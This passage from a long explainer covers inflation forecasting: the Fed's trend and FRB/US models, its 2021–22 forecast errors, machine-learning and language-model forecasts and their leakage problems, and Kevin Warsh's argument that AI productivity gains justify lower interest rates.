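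If the old trend is 2.5 percent, the reading is 4.0 percent and the fraction is 0.2, the new trend is 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.8 percent. The model treats the other 1.2 points as noise. If the next two readings are also 4.0 percent, the trend rises to 3.04 and then 3.23 percent. With quarterly readings, the trend takes about nine months to cover half the distance from 2.5 to 4.0 percent.

A larger fraction would make the estimate faster and more nervous. With 0.6, the first reading of 4.0 raises the trend to 3.4 percent, and if inflation then returns to 2.5 percent, the Fed has had a fright over nothing. The best fraction depends on how much the trend usually moves compared with the noise. If q is the variance of the trend's movements divided by the variance of the noise, then in this simple model the best fraction k satisfies

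q = k² / (1 − k).

For k = 0.2, q is 0.05, so a typical movement in the trend is a bit less than a quarter the size of the typical noise. For k = 0.6, q is 0.9, and the two are nearly equal in size.

Economists have to estimate q from past inflation. The trend moved a lot in the 1970s but hardly at all from the mid-1990s to 2019, so a model fitted to the later period barely changes its estimate of the trend after most surprises. In 2007, James Stock and Mark Watson proposed a version in which the two variances change over time, so the fraction can rise when inflation becomes volatile. Even that version needs several unusual readings before it can detect a change in how inflation behaves.

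### FRB/US and the staff's judgement

Fed staff estimate the effects of raising interest rates with FRB/US, a model of the whole economy that they have used since 1996. A trend model cannot show these effects because it does not include the causes of inflation. FRB/US consists of about 60 equations estimated from past data, and several hundred accounting identities and definitions that link them. It traces how a higher policy rate affects borrowing costs and spending, and through them unemployment and inflation. The staff can assume either that people form their expectations from past patterns or that they correctly foresee the model's results.

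The part that matters most for 2021 is the link from unemployment to prices, known as the Phillips curve. The equations in FRB/US are more elaborate, but a rough version is

inflation = expected inflation + 0.2 × (normal unemployment − actual unemployment) + effects of energy and import prices.

The 0.2 is typical of estimates from the decades before the pandemic. Suppose people expect 2 percent inflation in the long run, normal unemployment is 4 percent and actual unemployment falls to 3.5 percent. The formula then gives 2.1 percent inflation. To reach 5 percent without any contribution from energy or import prices, unemployment would have to be 15 points below normal, which is impossible.

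MNI reports that Warsh earlier criticized dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which economists build from an explicit theory of how households and firms plan ahead. The Fed has several. FRB/US is a looser mixture of theory and historical patterns. Both types have the same relevant weakness, which is that inflation in them returns to 2 percent fairly quickly as long as people trust the Fed to bring it there.

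Before each FOMC meeting, staff specialists in housing, energy, wages and other fields draw up their own projections, and senior economists reconcile them, so the forecast does not come from any single model. The staff use the FRB/US model to help keep the projections consistent and to estimate what would happen if, say, oil became much more expensive. When they think an equation is going wrong, they add or subtract an amount by hand. The Fed keeps these forecasts confidential for about five years.

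The Fed publishes projections four times a year from the members of the FOMC and the nonvoting regional bank presidents, up to 19 people in all. Each submits a personal forecast, and the Fed reports the median. They see the staff forecast first but do not have to follow it.

### The forecasts for 2021 and 2022

The table shows the median projections for PCE inflation, measured from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, and for the policy rate at the end of 2022.

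| Date of projection | Inflation in 2021 (%) | Inflation in 2022 (%) | Policy rate, end of 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| March 2021 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| June 2021 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| September 2021 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| December 2021 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| June 2022 | – | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Outcome | 5.5 to 6 | 5.5 to 6 | 4.4 |

The Fed's year-ahead inflation forecasts had typically been wrong by about one percentage point. The forecast for 2021 was wrong by almost four, and the one for 2022, made in December 2021, by about three. Most private forecasters did no better in early 2021.

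Throughout 2021, Fed officials raised their inflation forecast for the current year to match the latest figures but kept their forecast for the next year close to 2 percent. They believed the price increases came from the reopening of the economy and would soon stop.

Late or faulty price data explain little of the forecast errors. By mid-May 2021 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported CPI inflation of 4.2 percent for April, and a month later it reported 5.0 percent for May. In December 2021 the FOMC knew almost exactly how high inflation had been that year and still expected it to halve. Later revisions to the PCE index have added only a few tenths of a point.

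Two other sets of figures, on rents and employment, did mislead. Private listings showed rents for new tenants rising by more than 10 percent during 2021, while the CPI for tenants' rents rose only 3.3 percent, because it includes existing leases and checks each home's rent only every six months. It rose more than 8 percent the following year. This is the best example in favor of Warsh's real-time company data, because a forecaster who used the listings could have predicted the later increase. For employment, the bureau first reported 235,000 new jobs for August 2021 and later revised the number to about twice that. It underestimated job growth in several other months as badly. The labor market therefore looked weaker than it was, which seemed to justify waiting.

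Trimmed-mean measures of underlying inflation were also misleadingly low in 2021. They leave out items with extreme price changes, such as used cars, which cost 45 percent more in June 2021 than a year earlier. That summer the Dallas Fed's 12-month trimmed mean was still about 2 percent, while core PCE inflation, a cruder measure that gave better warning, was above 3.5 percent. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, cited trimmed means at Jackson Hole in August as a sign that the increases were not spreading. The Dallas measure was around 3 percent by the end of the year and kept rising through most of 2022.

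The models were a bigger cause of the failure. In March 2021 Congress approved $1.9 trillion of pandemic relief. Fed officials' median forecast for growth in 2021 rose from 4.2 percent in December to 6.5 percent in March, but their forecast for inflation in 2022 rose by only a tenth of a percentage point, as a flat Phillips curve implies. The economist Larry Summers had warned in February that the planned spending was at least three times the shortfall in output it was supposed to fill.

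Officials predicted unemployment quite well. In March 2021 they expected 4.5 percent at the end of that year and 3.9 percent at the end of 2022, and the actual rates were 4.2 and 3.6 percent. A difference of 0.3 points, multiplied by 0.2, adds less than a tenth of a point to inflation. Growth was slower than they had expected in both years, and in 2022 the economy grew by about 1 percent instead of 3.3 percent. Lower output and higher prices together suggest that supply had fallen short. Factories lacked computer chips, ports were congested and many people had left the workforce. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that most of the early surge came from energy, food and shortages in particular industries, and that the tight labor market became important only later. Heavy demand for goods made the shortages worse, so their finding does not rule out relief spending as a cause.

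The Fed's FRB/US model has no equation for shortages of parts such as computer chips, and an ordinary Phillips curve doesn't allow for prices rising sharply once an industry reaches full capacity. American data after the 1970s contain few examples of this, which is also a problem for machine-learning forecasts.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised energy and food prices further, and nobody could have expected the FOMC to forecast that in December 2021. But the FOMC also underestimated core PCE inflation, which excludes food and energy. Its median forecast for 2022 was 2.7 percent, and the outcome was about 5 percent.

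The simple trend model gives a rough idea of how much of the error was due to judgement. Core PCE inflation in the first three quarters of 2021 was about 2.5, 6 and 4.5 percent at annual rates. Starting from a trend of 2 percent and using a fraction of 0.2, the estimate rises to 2.1, then 2.9, then 3.2 percent. This cautious, old-fashioned method would have given a forecast half a point higher than the committee's 2.7 percent, though still far too low. With a fraction of 0.6, the result is 4.5 percent, close to what happened. But nobody had a good reason to choose 0.6 in advance, and it would have produced repeated false alarms in the calm years before the pandemic. By this comparison, the larger part of the error came from expectations that forecasters had formed from the previous 25 years of data, and a smaller part came from officials expecting inflation to fall faster than even a cautious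 model implied.

Judgement had a larger role in the decision to wait. In 1996 Greenspan set aside a model that predicted inflation because he trusted a view of supply that official figures did not yet support. Officials in 2021 also left interest rates alone because they expected supply shortages to ease soon. But inflation was low and steady in 1996, whereas in 2021 it was already well above target and rising. The Fed had also announced in 2020 that it would let inflation run moderately above 2 percent for a time to make up for years below it, and its forward guidance may have slowed the response further.

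The Fed first raised rates in March 2022, when CPI inflation was about 8 percent. The shortages eventually eased, and by late 2023 PCE inflation was below 3 percent without a recession. The supply explanation was therefore partly right, but inflation fell about two years later than it implied. But inflation never fully returned to target. At Jackson Hole in 2026, Warsh counted 65 months of elevated inflation and placed the responsibility "squarely with the central bank".

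## Machine learning and language models as inflation forecasters, 2018 to 2026

The Fed's errors in 2021 came mostly from models and expectations suited to 25 calm years. AI would improve on them if it could detect a lasting rise in inflation sooner. Economists have tested this with machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data) and, since about 2023, with language models, which learn from large amounts of text. Several of the new methods beat simple formulas, usually by small margins. But when language models estimated inflation in real time, so that the answer could not have been in their training data, they did worse than a small statistical model that the Cleveland Fed has run for years.

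### How economists score a forecast

To test a forecasting method, economists fit it to data up to some past month, use it to forecast the following year, and compare the forecast with what happened. They then move forward a month and repeat. They must keep the outcomes out of the data used for fitting, because a flexible program can fit past data almost perfectly and still forecast badly.

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error, which counts large misses heavily. Suppose a model misses inflation in four quarters by 0.5, −0.5, 1 and 0 percentage points, and a benchmark misses by 1, −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Their scores are

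√((0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 0) / 4) = 0.61 and √((1 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25) / 4) = 0.79.

The model's error is 23 percent smaller. Some researchers leave out the square root, and the same result then becomes a 40 percent improvement.

An error of 0.61 points means little on its own, since inflation is easy to forecast in calm years, so economists compare it with the error of a simple benchmark. A random walk assumes that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the last one. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found in 2001 that the Phillips curve models of the time could not reliably beat it. A first-order autoregression, or AR(1), assumes that inflation drifts back to its average:

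forecast = average + b × (latest inflation − average)

If average inflation is 2 percent, current inflation is 5 percent and b is 0.9 a month, the forecast is 4.7 percent for the next month and about 2.8 percent a year ahead.

Professional forecasters and Fed staff usually do better than either formula, because they know about things like a coming tax change or last week's gasoline prices. Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared many methods in 2013 and found such judgement-based forecasts very hard to beat. A program that beats an AR(1) may therefore still be less accurate than the forecasts the Fed already has.

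### Random forests and neural networks

A linear regression multiplies each variable by a fixed number and adds up the results. In the formula

inflation next year = 1 + 0.5 × inflation now + 0.02 × rise in the oil price,

a 10 percent rise in the oil price always adds 0.2 points, whether factories are idle or running at full capacity. A decision tree instead sorts past months into groups. One split might separate months with unemployment below 4 percent from the rest, and the next might divide only the low-unemployment months by the oil price. The forecast is the average of what followed in the past months that resemble the present one.

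A single tree is erratic because a few unusual months can change its splits. A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each from a random sample of the months and with a random choice of variables at each split, and averages their forecasts. The trees make different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them. In principle, a forest can capture the sharp price rises that an ordinary Phillips curve misses when the economy is at full capacity.

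*Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) compared random forests with many other methods, using about 120 monthly series on the US economy going back to 1960. The methods forecast CPI inflation from 1990 to 2015, up to a year ahead, and the random forest was the most accurate. Its mean squared error was up to about 30 percent lower than that of the benchmarks, which were a random walk, an autoregression and Stock and Watson's trend model.

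That is about 16 percent after taking the square root. The study did not test random forests against the Fed's own year-ahead forecasts, but if a forest improved on those by as much, their typical error would fall from about one percentage point to 0.84. Under the Taylor rule, a difference of 0.16 points in inflation changes the policy rate by 0.24 points, which is about the size of the Fed's usual quarter-point move.

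*The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning* (Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva, 2024) repeated the experiment, extended it to October 2022 and added Canada and the United Kingdom. It confirmed the original result but found that other machine-learning methods could beat the random forest, depending on the country and period. *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest* (Beck and Wolf, 2025) adapted the random forest by giving its trees unequal and sometimes negative weights.

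An ordinary forest averages past outcomes, so its forecast can never exceed the highest inflation in its training data, whereas a linear regression can extrapolate beyond that range. CPI inflation barely passed 6 percent between 1990 and 2020, so a forest trained only on those years could not have predicted the 9 percent of June 2022.

Neural networks, which pass data through layers of adjustable weights, have a longer history in inflation forecasting. Emi Nakamura found in 2005 that they forecast inflation more accurately than autoregressions one and two quarters ahead. In a 2025 study, Livia Paranhos tested a network that retains information from earlier months. It roughly matched the common benchmarks for US inflation and did best at long horizons and in uncertain times.

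### Language models and leakage

Language models can take in news, speeches and company reports as well as statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici of the St. Louis Fed asked Google's language model PaLM to forecast inflation as of successive dates from 2019 to 2023, and told it to use no information from after each date. They compared its forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. PaLM's squared errors were smaller than the survey's in most years and at almost all horizons. Its forecasts also returned to 2 percent more slowly, which would have been right in 2021, when most economists expected a quick return.

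However, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici call these forecasts "in-sample", because PaLM's training text overlapped with the forecast period. If a model's training text includes a 2022 newspaper report that inflation reached 9 percent, the model can reproduce that figure without forecasting it. Researchers call this leakage, or lookahead bias.

In 2025, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu tested whether a language model could recall past values of economic and financial variables. It often reproduced values from before its training cut-off almost exactly, according to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). Telling the model to respect a past date did not prevent this, nor did hiding identifying details in the question.

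Economists at the Fed found that the models' memory is also imprecise. Their figures for output growth mixed first estimates with later revisions. The release dates they gave for statistics were roughly right but sometimes off by several days, according to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026). A model asked to forecast as of 10 May could therefore use a figure published on 12 May.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, devised a way to check whether a language model can ignore information from after a given date when instructed to. They gave three models the policy rate, output growth and CPI inflation for a past quarter and asked for forecasts a year ahead. One version of the question used the true date, such as 15 May 2005, and the other dated the same figures around February 2030. Both versions included an instruction to use no knowledge from after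 May 2002 apart from those figures, so the two sets of forecasts should have matched.

Eliseev and Seleznev repeated each question 100 times for each of 80 quarters from 2005 to 2025. The answers differed significantly for all three models and all three variables, most visibly around the financial crisis and the pandemic. For 2010 to 2012, when the Fed kept its policy rate near zero, the models nearly always predicted a rate near zero under the true date but often predicted a higher one under the false date. Eliseev and Seleznev caution that a model might react to a date for reasons other than memory. But when they moved the knowledge cut-off close to the models' release, changing the future date made much less difference.

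Tests on past data cannot distinguish forecasting from recall of training data, so the finding that PaLM outperformed the professionals is weak evidence for Warsh's claim, though this does not prove that PaLM was a bad forecaster.

One remedy is to use a model whose training text stops at a known date and test it only on later events. A test on 2021, for example, requires a model trained only on text from before that year. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using language models, treats leakage as manageable if researchers choose the model and design the study carefully. Researchers have trained series of models with yearly cut-offs, but Eliseev and Seleznev point out that these are several orders of magnitude smaller than current language models, which lowers their quality. The alternative is to forecast figures that nobody has published yet.

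### Live tests

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models with web search live: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3. Every hour, each model estimated the next official figures for sixteen US indicators, covering the months from November 2025 to March 2026. Economists call such estimates nowcasts, because they concern a period that is still under way or has just ended. The paper compared the models' nowcasts with the median of Bloomberg's survey of economists and, for three of the indicators, with nowcasts by regional Fed banks.

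To combine the indicators, the researchers weighted each one by how strongly surprises in it had moved share prices in the past. They turned each nowcast into a predicted move in share prices after the release, and calculated

score = (C − M) / (C + M),

where M is the model's total squared error in predicting those moves and C is the error of simply trusting the Bloomberg survey. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a tie scores 0. GPT-5 scored 0.004, which is a tie, and the other three did somewhat worse than the survey.

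The models did well on production and housing but badly on prices. CPI inflation, PCE inflation and retail sales accounted for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall. The researchers also simulated one-dollar bets on each nowcast every hour, at prices from the prediction market Polymarket. For output, three of the four models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but for the CPI all four earned less than both the Cleveland Fed's nowcast and the Bloomberg survey.

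The betting results cover only the February and March figures. GPT-5's 1,423 bets on March output all concerned a single number, so they are far from 1,423 independent trials. The CPI result still deserves some weight because it is consistent with the main score.

In early April 2026, GPT-5 estimated March CPI inflation at about 2.7 percent. On 8 April its estimates jumped to around 3 percent in response to two releases that day, a government report showing falling gasoline stocks and the minutes of the March FOMC meeting, which warned of higher inflation. The new estimates were close to the official figure, but they came only two days before its release on 10 April, when drivers had already been paying March's gasoline prices for weeks.

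In July and August 2026, the same researchers tried to improve on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by organizing it as a team, with one copy directing, one doing research and one checking. The team scored 0.020, against −0.080 for the model on its own, mainly because its forecasts stayed closer to the Bloomberg survey. If the survey median is 0.3 percent and the actual figure is 0.4, a forecast of 0.5 misses by as much as the survey, and a forecast of 0.2 misses by twice as much. The model on its own made large departures from the survey and got the direction right only 38 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the team.

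All the language models in these tests date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer models compete with professional forecasters in contests on Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

Such contests resemble nowcasting more than the Fed's main problem. Finding and weighing recent news helps with a question that closes within a few months. Inflation in two years depends largely on events that have not happened and on what the Fed will do, so a model has less to look up. Forecasting contests also cover many unrelated topics, so they provide many trials in one summer. A test of two-year inflation forecasts that began with the 2026 models would have its first results in 2028.

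### Models trained on numbers

Time-series foundation models apply techniques from language models to numbers. They are trained on millions of data series, on anything from electricity use to retail sales, and can then forecast a series that was not in their training data without being refitted. In March 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank and research center for central banks, published one such model, BISTRO. BIS staff started from an existing model trained on 27 billion observations, only about 0.1 percent of them economic or financial, and trained it further on the BIS's own economic data.

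*BISTRO* (2026) presents the inflation surge of 2021 as its main example. In March 2021, both the BISTRO model and an AR(1) predicted that US inflation would settle near 2 percent. From June, BISTRO predicted more persistent inflation than the AR(1) did. In December, when the FOMC expected inflation to halve, BISTRO predicted high and rising inflation, which was close to what happened.

BIS staff acknowledge in a footnote that BISTRO's training data included this period. They reply that the series were unlabeled and gave monthly changes instead of the 12-month rates used in the test, and that a model that had memorized them would have predicted the surge perfectly. This rules out exact recall, but BISTRO may still have benefited from training on data in which inflation jumped and then persisted in many countries after 2021, which forecasters at the time did not have. Even so, its March 2021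 forecast gave no sign of the surge.

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, removed leakage differently. They trained a small model, also called MACROCAST, on about ten million computer-generated series. For each month they then adjusted it using further simulations and rearrangements of the figures available at the time, before later revisions. The adjustment takes nine minutes, so they could repeat it for every month from August 1999 to December 2024. They left out forecasts for the first half of 2020.

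The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by an AR(1)'s, so a number below 1 is an improvement. The figures for price indexes are medians for 18 series, and those for BISTRO are averages over four test periods (1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023–24) excluded from its training data.

| Forecast | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST, US price indexes | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
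| MACROCAST, US employment | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| BISTRO, US CPI inflation | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

MACROCAST improves on the AR(1) for prices by 4 percent one month ahead, but by only about 0.2 percent from three months on. For employment, it improves on the AR(1) by 25 percent one month ahead and 10 percent a year ahead. Chronos-2, a general model 120 times larger, did slightly better on prices one month ahead, though it may have benefited from leakage.

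BISTRO's results look far better than MACROCAST's, partly because the two were tested on different measures of inflation. MACROCAST predicted the change in each index's monthly inflation rate, which is mostly noise a year ahead. BISTRO predicted inflation over 12 months, in which much of the noise cancels out. One month ahead, eleven of the twelve monthly price changes are already known, which leaves little to improve. At 12 months, BISTRO roughly halved the AR(1)'s error, which would be a large gain if it lasted.

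There are reasons to doubt that it would. Four short periods contain very few independent year-ahead forecasts, and one year in which the AR(1) failed badly can dominate the average. In the BIS's results by country, statistically significant gains were fairly rare and came mainly at short and medium horizons. BISTRO was worse than the AR(1) at 12 months in several countries, including the United Kingdom and Italy. BIS staff recommend BISTRO as a low-effort first estimate and a benchmark for other models.

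### What central banks already use

Central banks began using machine learning well before Warsh spoke in Bangkok, mostly to give their staff additional information. In 2023, Michele Lenza and two colleagues at the European Central Bank (ECB) described a random forest that forecasts a range of possible inflation rates for the euro area. It was about as accurate as good linear models and surveys of forecasters. Its central forecasts closely followed the ECB's own, which suggests that the staff's judgement already allowed for some of the effects that linear models leave out.

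Text analysis gives central banks information that is not in the official statistics. Economists working with the Bank of England combined word counts from three British newspapers with machine learning and improved forecasts of output, unemployment and inflation, especially in periods of stress. BIS staff have trained language models on central bank documents and used other models to measure the mood of economic news. Economists also use language models for tasks such as coding, drafting and searching the literature, as *BISTRO* notes.

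University researchers have built inflation indicators from social media. In *LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (2025), GPT-4 rated 20,000 Chinese posts by whether they anticipated inflation or deflation. A smaller language model, trained on these ratings, turned other posts into a daily index. *Learning Inflation Narratives from Reddit* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual components of the US CPI. Such indexes are available weeks before official data, but people who post about prices are not a representative sample of shoppers.

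For same-day estimates, new data matter at least as much as new models. The Cleveland Fed updates its inflation nowcast every working day, using past price indexes and the latest oil and gasoline prices in fairly conventional regressions. The Chicago Fed's unemployment nowcast combines private data with official figures. Federal Reserve Board staff have estimated employment from the payroll company ADP's records and spending from card transactions. In Germany, Günter Beck and colleagues used weekly supermarket scanner data and machine learning to improve estimates of inflation for the current month.

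These examples support part of Warsh's claim, that more information and better tools will give the Fed a quicker view of prices. The Cleveland Fed's success casts some doubt on the rest, because an old-fashioned model with well-chosen data beat four language models that could search the web. Warsh was speaking of underlying inflation, however, and estimates of it are harder to test because economists can only check whether they helped to predict later inflation.

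### Rare episodes, wars and the Lucas critique

The United States has had only three large waves of inflation since 1960, with peaks in 1974, 1980 and 2022. A machine-learning model may be trained on hundreds of monthly observations of over a hundred variables, but the data include only three examples of what the Fed most wants to foresee. With so few, a variable that moved with inflation by coincidence, such as the price of one metal, can easily look like a cause.

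Researchers reply that models can learn from other countries and older data. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) finds that statistical methods that draw on a longer history predicted the 2021 inflation better than methods based on the calm decades before it. BIS staff found a similar effect when they gave BISTRO the actual path of inflation and asked it to predict the Fed's policy rate. With data only from 2011 to 2022, it predicted rates near zero despite high inflation, but with data going back to 1986, it predicted a sharp rise that was at first slightly faster than the real one. Foreign data help less than the number of countries suggests, however, because inflation rose almost everywhere at once in 2021. Artificial series like those used for MACROCAST can add variety but no new historical evidence.

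Wars and epidemics are a more obvious limit, because no model trained on economic data can predict them. Such models may, however, give better estimates of the consequences once a shock has happened. BISTRO, for example, predicts that a 9 percent rise in the oil price raises inflation by more than three times as much as a 3 percent rise, whereas a linear model would predict exactly three times as much. MACROCAST's advantage in forecasting employment and unemployment was largest around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when good forecasts are most useful. But it did worse than the AR(1) at predicting the policy rate during the Fed's rapid increases of 2022 and 2023.

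The economist Robert Lucas raised a deeper objection in 1976. Patterns in economic data depend partly on how people expect policymakers to behave, so they can change when policy does. This is the Lucas critique. Suppose that under a passive central bank, 90 percent of any inflation above 2 percent survives into the next year. If inflation is 4 percent, the correct forecast is

2 + 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 3.8 percent.

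A new central bank then convinces firms and workers that it will bring inflation down. They set prices and wages accordingly, and only 30 percent of the excess remains, so inflation falls to 2.6 percent. A program trained under the old policy will keep predicting 3.8 percent until enough new data arrive, even if it learned the old pattern well.

The same problem makes it risky to use such a program to decide what the Fed should do. When BIS staff feed BISTRO a path of higher policy rates, it predicts higher inflation. Central banks raise rates when inflation is high, so the two have often occurred together. Anyone who took the forecast as advice would cut rates to fight inflation. The FOMC needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and a program cannot predict that if it has learned only which things occur together.

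The usual reply is to use different models for different tasks. An AI system can forecast inflation assuming the Fed behaves much as it has in the past, and a cause-and-effect model, such as FRB/US, can estimate what a different decision would do. Models that economists can refit every month also adapt to a new policy sooner than models they rarely revise. This reply is convincing for forecasts a few months ahead, but less so for forecasts one or two years ahead. It also relies on cause-and-effect models, which are among those Warsh calls old-fashioned.

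Warsh's plans could also alter the patterns. If the Fed gives less forward guidance, bond yields may respond differently to inflation news. 24/7 Wall St. told traders that if the Fed adopts AI forecasts, past relationships between economic data and bond prices will no longer hold in the same way, which is the Lucas critique applied to markets. Successful forecasts would also make it harder to train later models. If an AI system warns of 5 percent inflation and the FOMC raises rates in time to keep it at 2.5 percent, the warning will look like a false alarm in the data. To judge such warnings fairly, the Fed's economists would have to record the interest rate path each forecast assumed.

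## 2025 to May 2026: Warsh's case that AI would allow lower interest rates

Warsh made his claim about the economy more than a year before he spoke in Bangkok about forecasting tools. He also concluded from it then that the Fed could lower the policy rate. That conclusion is harder to defend than the claim itself. Several economists who share his belief in AI's effect on productivity, including two of his colleagues on the Fed's board, think faster productivity growth would raise the neutral rate.

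### From a television interview to the Senate

In July 2025 Warsh, then a possible successor to Jerome Powell, said on the business channel CNBC that AI could reduce costs in the long run and called this a golden opportunity, according to the live notes in investingLive's *Kevin Warsh*. He worried that the Fed could not see it. He said its main model appeared out of date and called for "regime change", starting with a rate cut. The policy rate was then 4.25 to 4.5 percent.

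He gave a fuller version that November in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership* (Warsh 2025), where he predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", meaning that it would slow the rise in prices. He told the Fed to discard its forecast of weak growth and inflation of about 2.8 percent, 40 percent above target. He also said that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would double living standards within a generation. His claim holds only if it includes the growth that would have happened anyway. If growth rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, living standards double in 28 years instead of 47, but the extra point by itself makes people about a third richer over those 28 years.

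In the article, Warsh also argued for lower rates for a reason unrelated to AI. The Fed still owned trillions of dollars of bonds, most of which it had bought in earlier crises to hold down long-term interest rates. Warsh wanted to shrink this portfolio and "redeploy" the support as a lower policy rate. A smaller portfolio tends to raise long-term rates, which a lower policy rate would partly offset. Borrowers would face a different mix of rates, which might be no lower on average.

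Trump announced in January 2026 that he would nominate Warsh. *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (Kedia, 2026) notes that the president wanted the policy rate to fall by two to three percentage points. In making his argument, Warsh suggested that the economy's potential growth rate might be 3 percent instead of 2, and warned that a "backward looking" policymaker who waited for official data to confirm this would be "late easing". *Reforming the Federal Reserve* (Hetzel, 2026) quotes these remarks from a market analyst's report.

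At his confirmation hearing on 21 April 2026, Warsh told the Senate Banking Committee that "America's economic growth potential is rising" (Warsh, 2026, *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh*). Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator, asked what would happen to policy if the productivity surge did not arrive. Warsh conceded that the Fed lacked the data to count on it, according to MeriTalk. He said the Fed needed better data and more work on how the new investment could affect productivity. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, warned him that much of the talk about AI and productivity might be hype from people who wanted to sell stock.

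### From lower costs to lower rates

Warsh never set out his case as a formal argument, but its steps are clear enough. In his view, AI cuts firms' costs and raises potential output, but the Fed's models do not reflect this in time, so the Fed thinks the economy is overheating when it is not. He concludes that the Fed could let the economy grow faster without causing inflation, so the policy rate can be lower.

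Few economists dispute that AI will cut some costs, but they disagree about how much and how soon. Kedia, a research fellow at the Cato Institute, complains that Warsh acknowledges little of this uncertainty and calls Warsh's case "a forecast dressed as a framework". Productivity growth had already risen to about 2.4 percent a year over three years, from 1.5 percent in the 2010s, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). But the improvement began before most companies had adopted AI.

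History supports Warsh's view of the Fed's models. In a May 2026 speech published by the New York Fed, its president, John Williams, reviewed earlier changes in productivity growth. In the 1970s the White House's economic advisers lowered their estimate of the trend only gradually, then cut it sharply in 1979, many years after the slowdown had begun. Professional forecasters were also several years late to recognize shifts in the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Williams attributes these delays to noisy productivity figures rather than a lack of imagination. Even a standard statistical filter, which works like the trend model for inflation, reacts slowly. If the true trend jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 percent and the filter closes a fifth of the gap each year, its estimate after three years is only about 2 percent.

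Forecasters can also be late to recognize a slowdown. In the 1970s they missed one and so overestimated potential output, which many economists count among the reasons the Fed let inflation rise so high. A Fed chairman who assumes faster growth before the data confirm it is less likely to repeat the delay of the 1990s but more likely to repeat the mistake of the 1970s.

The Fed's leaders had also noticed the improvement. In a speech on 6 February, *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*, the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson (2026), discussed faster productivity growth at length. He said it might help bring inflation down and that strong productivity growth could support higher output and wages without adding to inflation, a step in the argument on which he and Warsh agree.

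The Taylor rule shows roughly how much the step matters. Suppose Fed staff believe that potential output grows by 2 percent a year when it really grows by 3, and the economy grows by 3 percent for two years. The staff see an output gap of plus 2 percent that does not exist, and the rule adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 percentage point to the policy rate. Greenspan avoided roughly this mistake in 1996. But avoiding it only means leaving the rate unchanged, and to justify a cut, Warsh needs supply to outgrow demand or inflation to fall.

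David Doyle, an economist at the bank Macquarie, told InvestmentNews (*For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals 'American Ingenuity'*, 2026) that at the hearing Warsh had described strong gains in supply and a more limited effect on demand. But Doyle noted that in the past, higher productivity had set off a surge of investment and pushed the neutral rate up.

### A one-off gain and lower inflation

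The last step, from lower inflation to lower rates, depends on whether AI lowers costs once or permanently speeds up growth. A speech published by the Chicago Fed (2025) makes the same distinction between a "one-time jump" in productivity and continuing growth.

Take an economy with inflation of 3 percent, a neutral rate of 1 percent and no output gap. The Taylor rule gives

1 + 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 percent.

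If AI unexpectedly lowers firms' costs by 1 percent a year for three years and firms pass on all the savings, inflation falls from 3 to 2 percent and the policy rate given by the rule falls from 4.5 to 3 percent. When costs stop falling after three years, inflation and the policy rate return to their earlier levels. Shoppers still benefit because prices stay about 3 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

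Even during those three years, if the Fed cut interest rates by more than the rule suggests, it would lose some of the disinflation that was the reason for cutting.

In the long run the Fed determines inflation, whatever AI does to costs. Warsh has said this himself, telling the Senate that "inflation is a choice" and using almost the same words earlier in the Journal. If the Fed chooses 2 percent inflation and achieves it, the policy rate will average r* + 2 over many years, so AI can change that average only by changing r*.

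Kedia suggests reconsidering the 2 percent inflation target so that cheaper production can show up in prices permanently. If productivity growth rose by one percentage point, the Fed could aim for 1 percent inflation, and wages would buy more because prices would rise more slowly. But this would not clearly lower the policy rate. If the neutral rate rose from 1 to 2 percent as the target fell from 2 to 1 percent, the average policy rate would stay at 3 percent.

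### Why faster growth could raise the neutral rate

The neutral rate is the interest rate at which the amount people want to save equals the amount firms want to invest. Faster expected growth raises it because firms want to borrow more and households save less.

Economists often sum up the household side in a formula:

r* = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, which in the long run roughly follows productivity. Rho (ρ) stands for impatience, the interest rate people would require to put off spending even if they expected no growth. Sigma (σ) measures how readily people shift spending between years when the interest rate changes.

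The formula comes from a simple account of how people plan. The higher the interest rate r, the more it pays to wait, so the faster they plan for their spending to grow:

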